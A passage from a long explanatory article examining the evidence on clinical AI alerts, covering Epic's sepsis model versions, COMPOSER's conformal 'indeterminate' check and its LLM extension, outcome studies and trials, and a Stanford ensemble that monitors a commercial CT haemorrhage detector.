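Simply tracking the share of patients with an alert might have revealed the change sooner. In the combined data, that share had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks before the first case, then reached 11% a week after it and 15% a week later. The number of alerts would have shown the change more slowly, because it fell slightly in the first of those two weeks as the hospitals emptied. Figures from a single hospital would fluctuate more, so a warning there might have come later or been less clear.

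A hospital that relies on nurses' complaints can also miss a model that has stopped flagging sepsis, because missing alerts prompt no complaints. A downward shift in mammography scores would likewise only lighten the workload. Staff may then blame each missed case on the difficulty of the disease. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals give clinicians an easy way to report doubts about a model, tell them what came of each report, and monitor the model's inputs and outputs.

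### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 uses a different definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They counted a patient as septic if doctors ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, and if a standard score of organ function worsened by two or more points around the same time.

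All four systems had retrained the model on their own past patients. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases before onset. OHSU is Oregon Health & Science University.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
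| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV per patient | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts evaluated per true case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Version 2 clearly outperformed version 1, which ran in the background on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%.

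Even so, most alarms were false. The table's figures imply that the model would flag roughly 50 new patients a day at Michigan, about seven of whom would develop sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than OHSU, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients.

The last two rows differ because PPV counts each patient once, while the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. A patient whose score stays high for hours can generate many alerts. If staff evaluated every score above the threshold, they would review 21 to 35 scores for each one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours, or 24 to 69 for each one that preceded it within four hours.

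The model performed better at the two systems where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours of a score was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care is seriously ill, so abnormal measurements are less useful for identifying those with sepsis.

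The 60% sensitivity leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before they had a blood count. Wong and colleagues excluded them because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour without one. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. At Michigan, the model flagged 60% of the remaining patients, so it gave a usable warning for about 42% of all sepsis cases. Doctors may recognise many of the excluded patients without the model, since they arrive already ill, but that does not make the model more sensitive. Epic gives written advice on when to distrust a score, whereas COMPOSER, a deep-learning sepsis model, can withhold the score automatically.

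Version 2 seems to depend much less than version 1 on signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. When Wong and colleagues kept only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. In the cases it caught, the model was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the site. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC for Sepsis-3 when they excluded scores from after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, so the result depends on which order is taken as the first sign that doctors suspect sepsis.

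Neither study can show how well the model finds sepsis that doctors never recognise. Under Sepsis-3 as the researchers applied it, a patient who never received a culture and antibiotics counts as not having sepsis, so a correct alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. The alerts could also have biased the results in the model's favour at the four systems, where clinicians saw them, by prompting doctors to order cultures and antibiotics that helped patients meet the definition. The proportion of patients with sepsis did not rise after the switch to version 2, which suggests that this effect was small.

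### Copying another hospital's threshold

In version 2, a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis, and the risk that a given score represents differs between hospitals. Hospitals treat different patients and measure and record data differently, and retraining the model at a hospital changes how it converts a patient's record into a score.

If Michigan raised its threshold from 14 to Emory's 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Septic patients who scored between the two thresholds would no longer trigger an alert. If Emory lowered its threshold to 14, the model would catch more sepsis there but produce many more false alarms.

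A threshold from the manufacturer has the same weakness. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommends 25 as a starting point for evaluating version 2. That is too high to catch 60% of cases at Michigan, while the other three systems could set it higher and still catch 60%. Keeping an old threshold after an upgrade is also risky. Epic suggested values from 5 to 8 for version 1, but 21% of all encounters at Mass General Brigham reached a score of 9 on version 2, so the old thresholds would flag at least that share.

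To choose its own threshold, a hospital can run the model silently, which means recording the scores without showing them to clinicians. Dutta and colleagues did this for 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024, after retraining the model on about 250,000 earlier ones. They could then see what each threshold would have caught and how many patients it would have flagged:

- **A threshold of 9 for all encounters** caught 82% of sepsis cases with a PPV of 11%.
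- **A threshold of 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department** caught 69% with a PPV of 20%, but it would still have flagged 36% of those patients.

No threshold gave a PPV above 50%. Adjusting the threshold therefore cannot make most alerts correct.

The choice also depends on what the hospital counts as sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against two other definitions, one the American government uses to judge hospitals' quality of care and one designed for public health surveillance. The AUROC was 0.94 for the first and 0.85 for the second, compared with 0.89 for Sepsis-3. PPV was lower for both, at about 7% and 6%, partly because fewer patients met those definitions.

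### Silencing repeated alerts

Hospitals often reduce the burden on staff by silencing further alerts for a patient once someone has responded to one. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours and found that this produced far fewer alerts, but most of those that remained were still false.

Silencing an alert can also suppress a later one that staff need. A nurse may check a flagged patient at 10 p.m., find no sign of infection and silence the alert until 6 a.m. If the patient develops an infection and deteriorates at 3 a.m., the software sends no alert.

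Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals, without local retraining and with a threshold of 25. The model appeared to perform well when judged by the highest score before sepsis or during the stay, with an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. They then checked every hour whether a recent high score had correctly predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. By this measure, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one reduced the AUROC to 0.53, close to chance.

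The researchers suggest that patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early on, and the silencing rule then blocks further alerts in the hours before onset. They did not trace individual patients to confirm this, and local retraining might have improved all the figures. The result is still a good reason for a hospital to test its silencing rule together with the model. Ending the silence when the score rises sharply might avoid some of the problem, but it would bring back some of the alerts.

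Staff also need a quick way to sort true alerts from false ones. Wong and colleagues suggest a check by the bedside nurse or a short team meeting. SCCM's guideline supports such meetings after a positive screen, based on low-certainty evidence. Checking alerts protects patients from unnecessary antibiotics, but it doesn't help patients whose scores never reach the threshold.

### Versions in use

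Many hospitals had not moved to version 2, the better model. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 healthcare organisations were running version 1 in May 2025 and 78 were running version 2. By August, according to Wong and colleagues, version 2 had reached 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

These numbers weaken Epic's response to a recent review of its prediction tools. TechTarget reports that the review, which covered studies up to August 2025, found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of those studies had tested first-generation models and that the current model could be adapted to each hospital. Version 2 can be adapted in this way, but that does not help patients in hospitals that still run version 1.

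There is also no good evidence yet on whether version 2 saves lives. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths, and Dutta and colleagues kept the scores hidden, so the model could not have affected anyone's care. A trial would need to compare deaths and unnecessary antibiotic courses between patients whose clinicians receive the alerts and similar patients whose clinicians do not.

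## COMPOSER: a sepsis model that declines to predict

Epic's sepsis model gives a score even when a patient is unlike anyone in its training data. COMPOSER, a deep network from the University of California San Diego, first checks whether a patient's record resembles its training data. If it does not, the model outputs "indeterminate" instead of a score. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes three modules that run in sequence every hour. The first prepares the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data, the second determines whether to allow a prediction, and the third estimates the risk of sepsis.

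### Old and missing measurements

Staff do not measure everything every hour, so the latest value of a blood test may be a day old. COMPOSER carries the last value forward, or uses the training average if there is none. It then multiplies each value by a weight that shrinks with age:

weight = 2 / (1 + e^(*a*²*t*/24))

Here *t* is the number of hours since the measurement, and *a* is a number learned in training, separately for each kind of measurement. A new value has a weight of 1. If *a* is 1, the weight falls to 0.54 after one day and 0.24 after two. COMPOSER expresses each value as a distance from the training average, so a smaller weight moves an old reading towards that average. An encoder, a layer of 40 neurons, then condenses the patient's data into 40 numbers.

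This design limits what the network can learn from how often staff take measurements. Doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about, so a network that counts tests can reproduce their suspicions, as the first Epic model did. Testing habits also differ between hospitals. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of another sepsis network, whose inputs included markers for missing values. The network's AUROC was 0.84 on American data but 0.67 on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. The markers may have contributed to the drop, but the Berlin data also lacked culture results, so the researchers had to define sepsis differently there.

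### Conformal prediction

COMPOSER's second module uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for judging whether a new case fits in with a stored set of reference cases. The method needs a strangeness score, which is a number that rises the less a case resembles the others. It calculates this score for the new case and for each of the *n* reference cases, then counts the reference cases that are at least as strange as the new one. If there are *k* of them,

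*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*n* + 1)

The added 1 counts the new case itself. A small *p* means the new case is among the strangest, and the method rejects it if *p* is at or below a chosen level. The table shows some results for 99 reference cases and a level of 0.05.

| Reference cases at least as strange | *p* | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/100 = 0.01 | Reject |
| 4 | 5/100 = 0.05 | Reject |
| 5 | 6/100 = 0.06 | Accept |
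| 29 | 30/100 = 0.30 | Accept |

If the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, the new patient has a 5% chance of being among the five strangest. At this level, the method therefore rejects at most 5% of patients who come from the same population as the reference cases. Statisticians call this a coverage guarantee, because at least 95% of such patients pass. It does not establish how many unfamiliar patients the method will catch, or whether the prediction for an accepted patient will be correct.

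Dataset shift breaks the guarantee because patients from a new hospital, or from the same hospital during an epidemic, are no longer exchangeable with the reference cases, so the method might reject 2% of them or 40%. It may still be useful, since a patient with very unusual values will get a small *p*. But it can miss concept shift. In April 2020, for example, a patient with a fever from COVID-19 could have looked much like earlier patients with bacterial sepsis and passed the check.

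### How COMPOSER applies the method

COMPOSER measures strangeness by treating each patient's 40 numbers as an arrow. Two arrows have a similarity of 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A case's strangeness score is the negative sum of its similarities to all the other cases.

COMPOSER uses two reference sets, one from patients who were developing sepsis and one from patients who were not, because sepsis is rare and septic patients might look unusual in a single random sample. A patient passes if *p* is above 0.05 for either set. COMPOSER's formula for *p* leaves out both added 1s, which makes little difference when the reference sets are large. The third module, a small network, then turns the patient's 40 numbers into a risk between 0 and 1.

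In tests, COMPOSER rejected 14% to 25% of hourly records, far more than expected at the 5% level, even at UC San Diego. The choice of reference cases is probably one reason. The researchers selected them by how complete the records were and how accurately the network predicted them, using the cut-offs that gave the best performance. An ordinary patient with an incomplete record is not exchangeable with these cases, so the coverage guarantee does not strictly apply to COMPOSER even without dataset shift. A hospital therefore has to measure the rejection rate on its own patients.

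### The 2021 validation

Shashikumar and colleagues used records of 515,720 patients from emergency departments and intensive care units at UC San Diego and Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. COMPOSER declined to score about 20% of hourly records from patients without sepsis and 8% from those developing it. In the median test group, 1.1% of septic patients had no score at any time when a warning would have counted as correct. Low scores caused more of the missed cases, since 4% to 10% of septic patients never triggered a timely alarm.

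The researchers had trained COMPOSER only on UC San Diego patients, so Emory was the external test. They compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network that scored every patient. The false alarm rates below are for a 20-bed unit.

| | Intensive care, plain network | Intensive care, COMPOSER | Emergency, plain network | Emergency, COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.910 | 0.925 | 0.910 | 0.938 |
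| Specificity | 67.0% | 90.7% | 82.1% | 94.7% |
| False alarms per hour | 5.9 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| PPV | 23.0% | 24.3% | 13.0% | 13.4% |

False alarms fell by about 86% in intensive care and 78% in the emergency department, but this does not fit well with the PPVs in the last row. The plain network's PPV of 23.0% means 3.3 false alarms for each true one, and COMPOSER's 24.3% means 3.1. If both PPVs are right, false alarms could fall by 86% only if true alarms fell by nearly as much, yet COMPOSER still flagged 91% of septic patients in intensive care at least once. The plain network's figures also conflict with each other. Only about 3% of hourly records in intensive care came from the period before sepsis, so at the plain network's false alarm rate, even perfect detection would have given a PPV of about 9%, not 23%. The researchers may have counted alarms differently for the two measures,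 so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

It is also unclear how much of the reduction came from the conformal check, because the plain network lacked both that check and COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements.

Some false alarms were still useful. About half were for patients who, within 72 hours, had a suspected infection without organ failure, needed a ventilator or drugs to support their blood pressure, or met another of six criteria for serious illness or risk.

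### What to do with "indeterminate"

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat a patient whose result is indeterminate differently from one with a low score. A low score is evidence against sepsis, while an indeterminate result is not evidence either way. A nurse who takes an indeterminate result as reassurance makes the mistake that the check is meant to prevent.

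Alerting a nurse every time COMPOSER declines to predict would be impractical. In intensive care, it left about a quarter of hourly records undecided. In a 20-bed unit, that would mean about five patients at any hour and 120 alerts a day, compared with about 20 false alarms a day at Emory.

Most of those extra alerts would also be unnecessary. Suppose 3% of 10,000 hourly records come from patients developing sepsis. At the overall rejection rates, COMPOSER would label 24 of these 300 records indeterminate, along with 1,940 of the other 9,700. Only about 1.2% of indeterminate results would come from patients developing sepsis. In the validation, between 0.4% and 1.2% of negative results came from such patients, so patients with indeterminate results were not at especially high risk on average.

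Rejections would be easier to manage if the response depended on the reason. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest grouping rejected patients by whether they have a lot of missing data and whether their underlying risk score is high or low. If data are missing, the nurse can take the patient's temperature or ask for a blood test. If the record is complete but unusual, more measurements may not help, and a doctor would have to assess the patient without the model.

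The version of COMPOSER that UC San Diego put into use in December 2022 alerts a nurse only when a score is above the threshold. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) lists three possible responses: no infection suspected, treatment or tests already in progress, or "will notify MD immediately". An indeterminate result triggers no alert, so the patient receives usual care. In runtime assurance terms, usual care is the fallback, but the clinicians providing it are not told that the model has declined to predict.

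Other safeguards operate over longer periods. A dashboard compares the median of each input with limits from the training data, and the team checks sensitivity and PPV every two weeks. The team has a written plan to retrain the model if performance falls below a set level, but had not needed to do so by the time of the study. Shashikumar and colleagues also suggest tracking the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate results, because a rise could reveal a change in patients or record-keeping before confirmed diagnoses do.

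### Reading the clinical notes

A later version, COMPOSER-LLM, looks for more information when a score is close to the threshold. Such a score is different from an indeterminate result, because the patient looks familiar but the risk is neither clearly high nor clearly low. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, describe how it works:

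1. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert without any reading of notes.
2. For a score from 0.5 to 0.75, an open language model called Mixtral searches the patient's notes for about 50 signs and symptoms, such as confusion or a positive blood culture. It answers yes or no three times for each, and the majority counts.
3. A probability formula uses the answers to rank severe sepsis among 19 conditions, most of which can resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis.
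4. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is in the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

The researchers ran COMPOSER-LLM silently in two emergency departments from May to June 2024, on 754 patient visits with at least one score above 0.5. Sensitivity was 70.8%, the same as for COMPOSER alone, while PPV rose from 25.1% to 58.2%. A separate test on earlier visits used the language model to diagnose sepsis directly whenever a score was in the uncertain range. Sensitivity was only 34.4%, so the language model was much more useful for finding symptoms than for making the diagnosis.

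The PPV is probably too high because the study scored alerts unevenly. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was anywhere in the top five conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. If sepsis ranked third for a patient who did not have it, staff could receive an alert that the study did not count as false.

The system can also repeat suspicions that doctors have recorded in clinical notes. The researchers reduced this risk by excluding predictions made after a patient had received antibiotics, but a doctor may record a suspicion before treatment begins.

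Two of the researchers reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Those alerts might have been useful, although an outside review would have been more convincing. Staff did not see the alerts, so the study cannot show whether COMPOSER-LLM helps patients.

### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

Boussina and colleagues studied outcomes for patients with sepsis in UC San Diego's two emergency departments, where the original COMPOSER has been in clinical use. They compared 5,065 patients from the 705 days before COMPOSER's alerts began with 1,152 from the 145 days afterwards. They used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened in the later period without the alerts, accounting for season, age, other illnesses, COVID-19 and how busy the departments were.

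| | Before | Expected without alerts | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics in time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The estimated reduction in deaths is 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 17% in relative terms, which corresponds to 22 lives. The measured death rate fell by only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points, more than half of the reported benefit, come from the statistical model's estimate that the death rate would otherwise have risen. That estimate is plausible because the later period ran from December to April and sepsis is deadlier in winter.

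Every emergency department in the study had the alerts during the later period, so there was no direct comparison group. Deaths fell significantly at the hospital that serves many poorer patients but not at the specialist referral hospital. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that patients at the referral hospital may have been too ill for earlier treatment to make a difference. They also note that staff who know they are being observed may work more carefully for a while. Nurses had been trained on sepsis and the new alerts, and that training alone could have improved care.

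As in the study that linked Epic's alerts to fewer deaths, staff may also have diagnosed more mild cases, because patients counted as septic only if doctors ordered a blood culture and gave at least four days of antibiotics. The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the change and 7.9 afterwards, which could be due to either extra diagnoses or winter. But patients' average organ function and blood lactate at the onset of sepsis did not change, which suggests they were about as ill as before.

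The number of alerts is another reason for doubt. COMPOSER produced about 235 a month, or roughly 1,120 over the study. If a fifth were correct, as in the earlier validation, they identified at most about 225 patients with sepsis. At the expected death rate of 11.4%, about 26 of those patients would have died without the alerts. To save 22 lives, the alerts alone would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths. The flagged patients may have been sicker than average, or the project may have made staff more watchful for sepsis in all patients, as Boussina and colleagues also suggest. In the second case, much of the benefit may have come from training and attention rather than the network's predictions.

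Patients whose nurses chose to notify a doctor received antibiotics sooner, but nurses probably chose that response for patients who already looked infected. The study did not examine patients without sepsis, so it does not show how many received unnecessary antibiotics.

### Fast and slow responses to TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, has similar evidence from more patients. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, it produced 31,591 alerts at five hospitals and had a sensitivity of 82%. Staff evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. At one hospital, staff had asked that TREWS alert them only after a sign of organ dysfunction, and it did so. This probably reduced false alarms but also gave staff less warning.

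The study of deaths covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026).

The comparison included only patients who had an alert, so it does not show what would have happened without TREWS. Clinicians also did not choose at random which alerts to confirm quickly. A patient with a high fever and an obvious infection is easier to diagnose, and may be easier to treat, than one with vague symptoms. A slow response may mean that the ward was short of staff, which could harm the patient in other ways. These differences could make fast confirmation look more beneficial than it was. Taj and colleagues rate the study's risk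 of bias as serious and that of COMPOSER's study as moderate. Even so, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, describes the TREWS study as a trial that showed reduced mortality.

### Randomised trials

Randomisation would avoid most of these problems, but the few trials of learned sepsis alerts have been small:

- **American emergency department, 598 patients.** An alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist reduced the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. Boussina and colleagues identify the model as Epic's.
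- **Thai emergency department, 574 patients.** With a learned alert, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% with a conventional rule-based alert. The median time fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46.
- **Intensive care, 142 patients.** Boussina and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which a machine-learning alert reduced deaths and shortened hospital stays. A trial of this size can easily overestimate an effect on deaths.

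The first result shows that even a model with poor accuracy may help if its alerts reach someone who can speed up treatment. The pharmacist's message may have mattered as much as the score. Taj and colleagues conclude that learned alerts improve the process of care but that evidence that they benefit patients remains limited.

Trials of other automated systems have had mixed results. SCREEN, a trial at five hospitals, used a simple rule instead of a learned model. According to Critical Care Reviews, wards switched from hidden to visible alerts in a staggered sequence. Screening lowered in-hospital mortality at 90 days, according to the news report *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, Leisman, Deng and colleagues tested pager messages about overdue sepsis care, sending them in alternate weeks.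 More patients received the recommended care with the messages than without (22.7% against 17.1%), but mortality was almost the same (8.4% against 8.3%). With 1,377 patients, the study could easily have missed a reduction as large as the one reported for COMPOSER.

A trial of COMPOSER would need about 4,100 septic patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%. The two San Diego departments would take almost three years to see that many, so a faster trial would need more hospitals. Researchers in Taiwan ran a larger trial, with 15,965 patients, of a different learned alert that warned doctors when a patient's heart recording suggested a high risk of death. Taj and colleagues report that 3.6% of patients in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% under usual care.

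## Brain haemorrhage on CT: other networks checking a commercial detector

A hospital that buys software to detect bleeding in the brain usually cannot build a check into the network, as COMPOSER's developers could, because the manufacturer does not disclose how the network works. Researchers at Stanford University have tried to check such a product by running five other networks on the same scan and counting how many agree with its result.

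### The detector in the emergency department

Doctors use computed tomography (CT) to look for an intracranial haemorrhage, which is bleeding inside the skull. A CT scanner combines X-rays into cross-sections of the head, in which fresh blood appears brighter than brain tissue. The scan is quick, but a radiologist may not read it immediately. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* lists night shifts, busy periods and staff shortages as common reasons for delay.

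A detector analyses each scan as it arrives and alerts staff if it finds signs of bleeding. Singapore General Hospital uses a tool called iScreen that does this within a few minutes, according to Yap (2026) in *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans*. American regulations in the eCFR define this kind of triage software as notifying clinicians about urgent scans without removing any scan from the reading queue. Standard care remains the default for every patient, so if the detector misses a bleed, clinicians read that scan in the usual order.

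Waiting is most dangerous for patients who take anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, because the bleed can keep growing. *Reversing Anticoagulants* cites recommendations to reverse the drug's effect and control blood pressure within 60 minutes. In an American stroke registry cited by *Real-world andexanet alfa utilization*, patients who received reversal treatment more than 60 minutes after arrival had 22% higher odds of dying in hospital or leaving for a hospice. *Beating the clock* found that Dutch hospitals took a median of 49 minutes to start reversal, and at least 90 minutes for a quarter of patients.

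The harm from missing a bleed altogether is harder to measure. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* found lower mortality among haemorrhage patients whose diagnosis may have been missed at an earlier visit than among those admitted straight away, probably because doctors mostly miss mild cases. In earlier studies that compared only patients with the least severe bleeds, the misdiagnosed patients did worse.

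Detectors also tend to miss small bleeds. Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model*, tested one product on 48,208 scans, 6.5% of which showed a haemorrhage. The product detected 95.9% of bleeds larger than 10 millimetres but only 75.2% of small ones. Its overall sensitivity was 81.5%, compared with 93.6% in the data behind its FDA clearance. Its specificity was higher than in those data (97.4% against 92.3%), so a stricter threshold may explain part of the drop in sensitivity. A meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, gives a pooled sensitivity of 94.5%, which would have overestimated the product's sensitivity at that hospital.

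Alerts do not always speed up care either. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* reports a 2024 study in which a triage detector did not make radiologists more accurate or faster at reporting. Radiologists working without the software were more accurate than the software alone.

### Confidence without access to the network

Most methods for estimating a network's confidence need access to the network. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same scan through the network many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measures how much the answer varies. Another method trains several copies of the network from different random starting weights and compares their answers. A hospital can't use either method on a product whose weights and training data are secret.

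Some products do report a probability along with their yes-or-no answer, but these probabilities can be misleading even when they rank patients well. *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) tested four detectors on 436 emergency scans in Seoul. Three of the detectors reported probabilities, which the researchers evaluated with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a bleed, 0 for none). Lower is better. One product had an AUROC above 0.95 for every type of bleed but Brier scores of 0.15 to 0.16. Since 12% of the patients had a bleed, a program that gave everyone a probability of 12% would have scored about 0.11.

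Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, tested a prototype's own confidence score as a threshold for clinical use. The product the Stanford researchers wanted to monitor gave a yes-or-no answer and pointed out suspicious slices of the scan, but it did not report a confidence score.

### Five networks and a count

The Stanford method is called the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM). An ensemble is a group of models that perform the same task. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five networks with different architectures to detect haemorrhage, using 18,370 scans that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) released for a 2019 competition.

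The five networks process each scan at the same time as the commercial product, and each gives its own yes or no. The monitor then counts how many match the product's answer. Fang and colleagues set the thresholds with advice from radiologists, based on how often the product was right at each level of agreement:

| Product's output | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
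|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| No bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

"Similar" means about as reliable as the product's answers usually are. The monitor applies much stricter thresholds to a negative output, lowering confidence in it only if all five networks detect a bleed. If only four do, the radiologist sees no warning. Carey reports in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that the monitor displays its result as red, yellow or green while the radiologist interprets the scan.

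This is an output monitor with the radiologist as the fallback. It has to repeat the whole diagnostic task, and its components can also be wrong.

### Errors that all six networks made

Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 stored scans from Stanford, 1,315 of which showed a haemorrhage.

| | Product correct | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
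| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 8.5% of the scans where all five networks agreed with it and on 35% of the others. But the monitor missed 138 of the product's 592 errors, about 23%, because all five networks agreed with the wrong answer. The radiologist would have seen these answers marked as especially reliable.

Most of the 138 invisible errors were dangerous, because in 117 of them the product had missed a bleed. In the other 21, it had reported one that was not there. The product missed 532 bleeds in total, so its sensitivity on these scans was only about 60%.

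The published accuracy gains imply that the monitor would have marked about 100 of the 532 missed bleeds as doubtful, fewer than the 117 it would have marked as reliable. The other 315 or so would have fallen into the "similar" category, which carried no warning.

If the five networks made their mistakes independently and each missed 20% of bleeds, all five would miss the same bleed about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). The monitor would then probably catch all 532 bleeds that the product missed. In the test, however, 22% of those bleeds were missed by all five networks.

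The networks fail together partly because the scans are hard to read. A small bleed covers few pixels and may be barely brighter than the tissue around it, and changing the architecture cannot add information that the image lacks. In the Seoul comparison, the four commercial detectors each missed 17% to 35% of small bleeds but no large ones. The median volume of missed bleeds was less than a twentieth that of detected bleeds. The comparison included only 52 patients with a bleed and does not report whether the detectors missed bleeds in the same patients.

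Similar training data make the problem worse, because networks trained on few examples of a rare kind of bleed are all likely to handle it badly, whatever their architecture. Fang and colleagues do not know whether the product's manufacturer also used the RSNA scans. In a second test, they retrained an open-source detector on half of those scans and trained the monitor on the other half. The detector and monitor shared no training scans, but both halves came from the same collection.

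The same look-alikes can also fool the networks. Calcium deposits and some tumours are bright on CT, much like blood. When an Australian trauma centre checked 2,916 scans with a commercial detector, ten of the alerts were clearly false. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* traced six to image artefacts, two to calcification and two to normal structures (a fold of membrane between the halves of the brain, and a large vein).

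Adding networks helps only as long as they make different mistakes. In the Stanford test, the monitor became better at detecting the product's errors as the number of networks rose from one to four, but a fifth network added little by one of the two measures.

### How prevalence changes the benefit

Nearly half the test scans showed a haemorrhage, far more than in ordinary practice. Fang and colleagues therefore drew random samples in which 30%, 15% or 5% of scans showed one. They compared the monitor's benefit with its false alarms, meaning correct outputs that it marked as doubtful. The accuracy gain is the relative increase in the share of the product's outputs that are correct, assuming that radiologists fix every error the monitor marks. The figure for the largest gain comes from the journal, as Carey reports it.

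| Prevalence | Gain, positive outputs | False alarms, positive outputs | Gain, negative outputs | False alarms, negative outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38.6% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

For positive outputs, the gain was larger than the false-alarm rate at every prevalence. The gain was largest at 5%, because PPV is lower when disease is rare, which leaves more errors to catch. About 46% of the product's positive outputs would be correct at that prevalence, and the monitor would raise this to about 63%. Negative outputs are already 98% correct at 5% prevalence, so there is little to improve. The researchers concluded that the monitor had a net benefit for negative outputs only at 30% prevalence, although the gain and the false-alarm rate were almost equal at 15%.

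This comparison is a poor guide for a hospital, because it sets a relative gain against a share of all scans and gives every kind of error the same weight. The published percentages can be converted into approximate numbers of patients per 1,000 scans:

| Prevalence | False detections caught | Real bleeds marked doubtful | Missed bleeds caught | Correct negatives marked doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
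| 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 10 | 4 or 5 | 11 | 13 |
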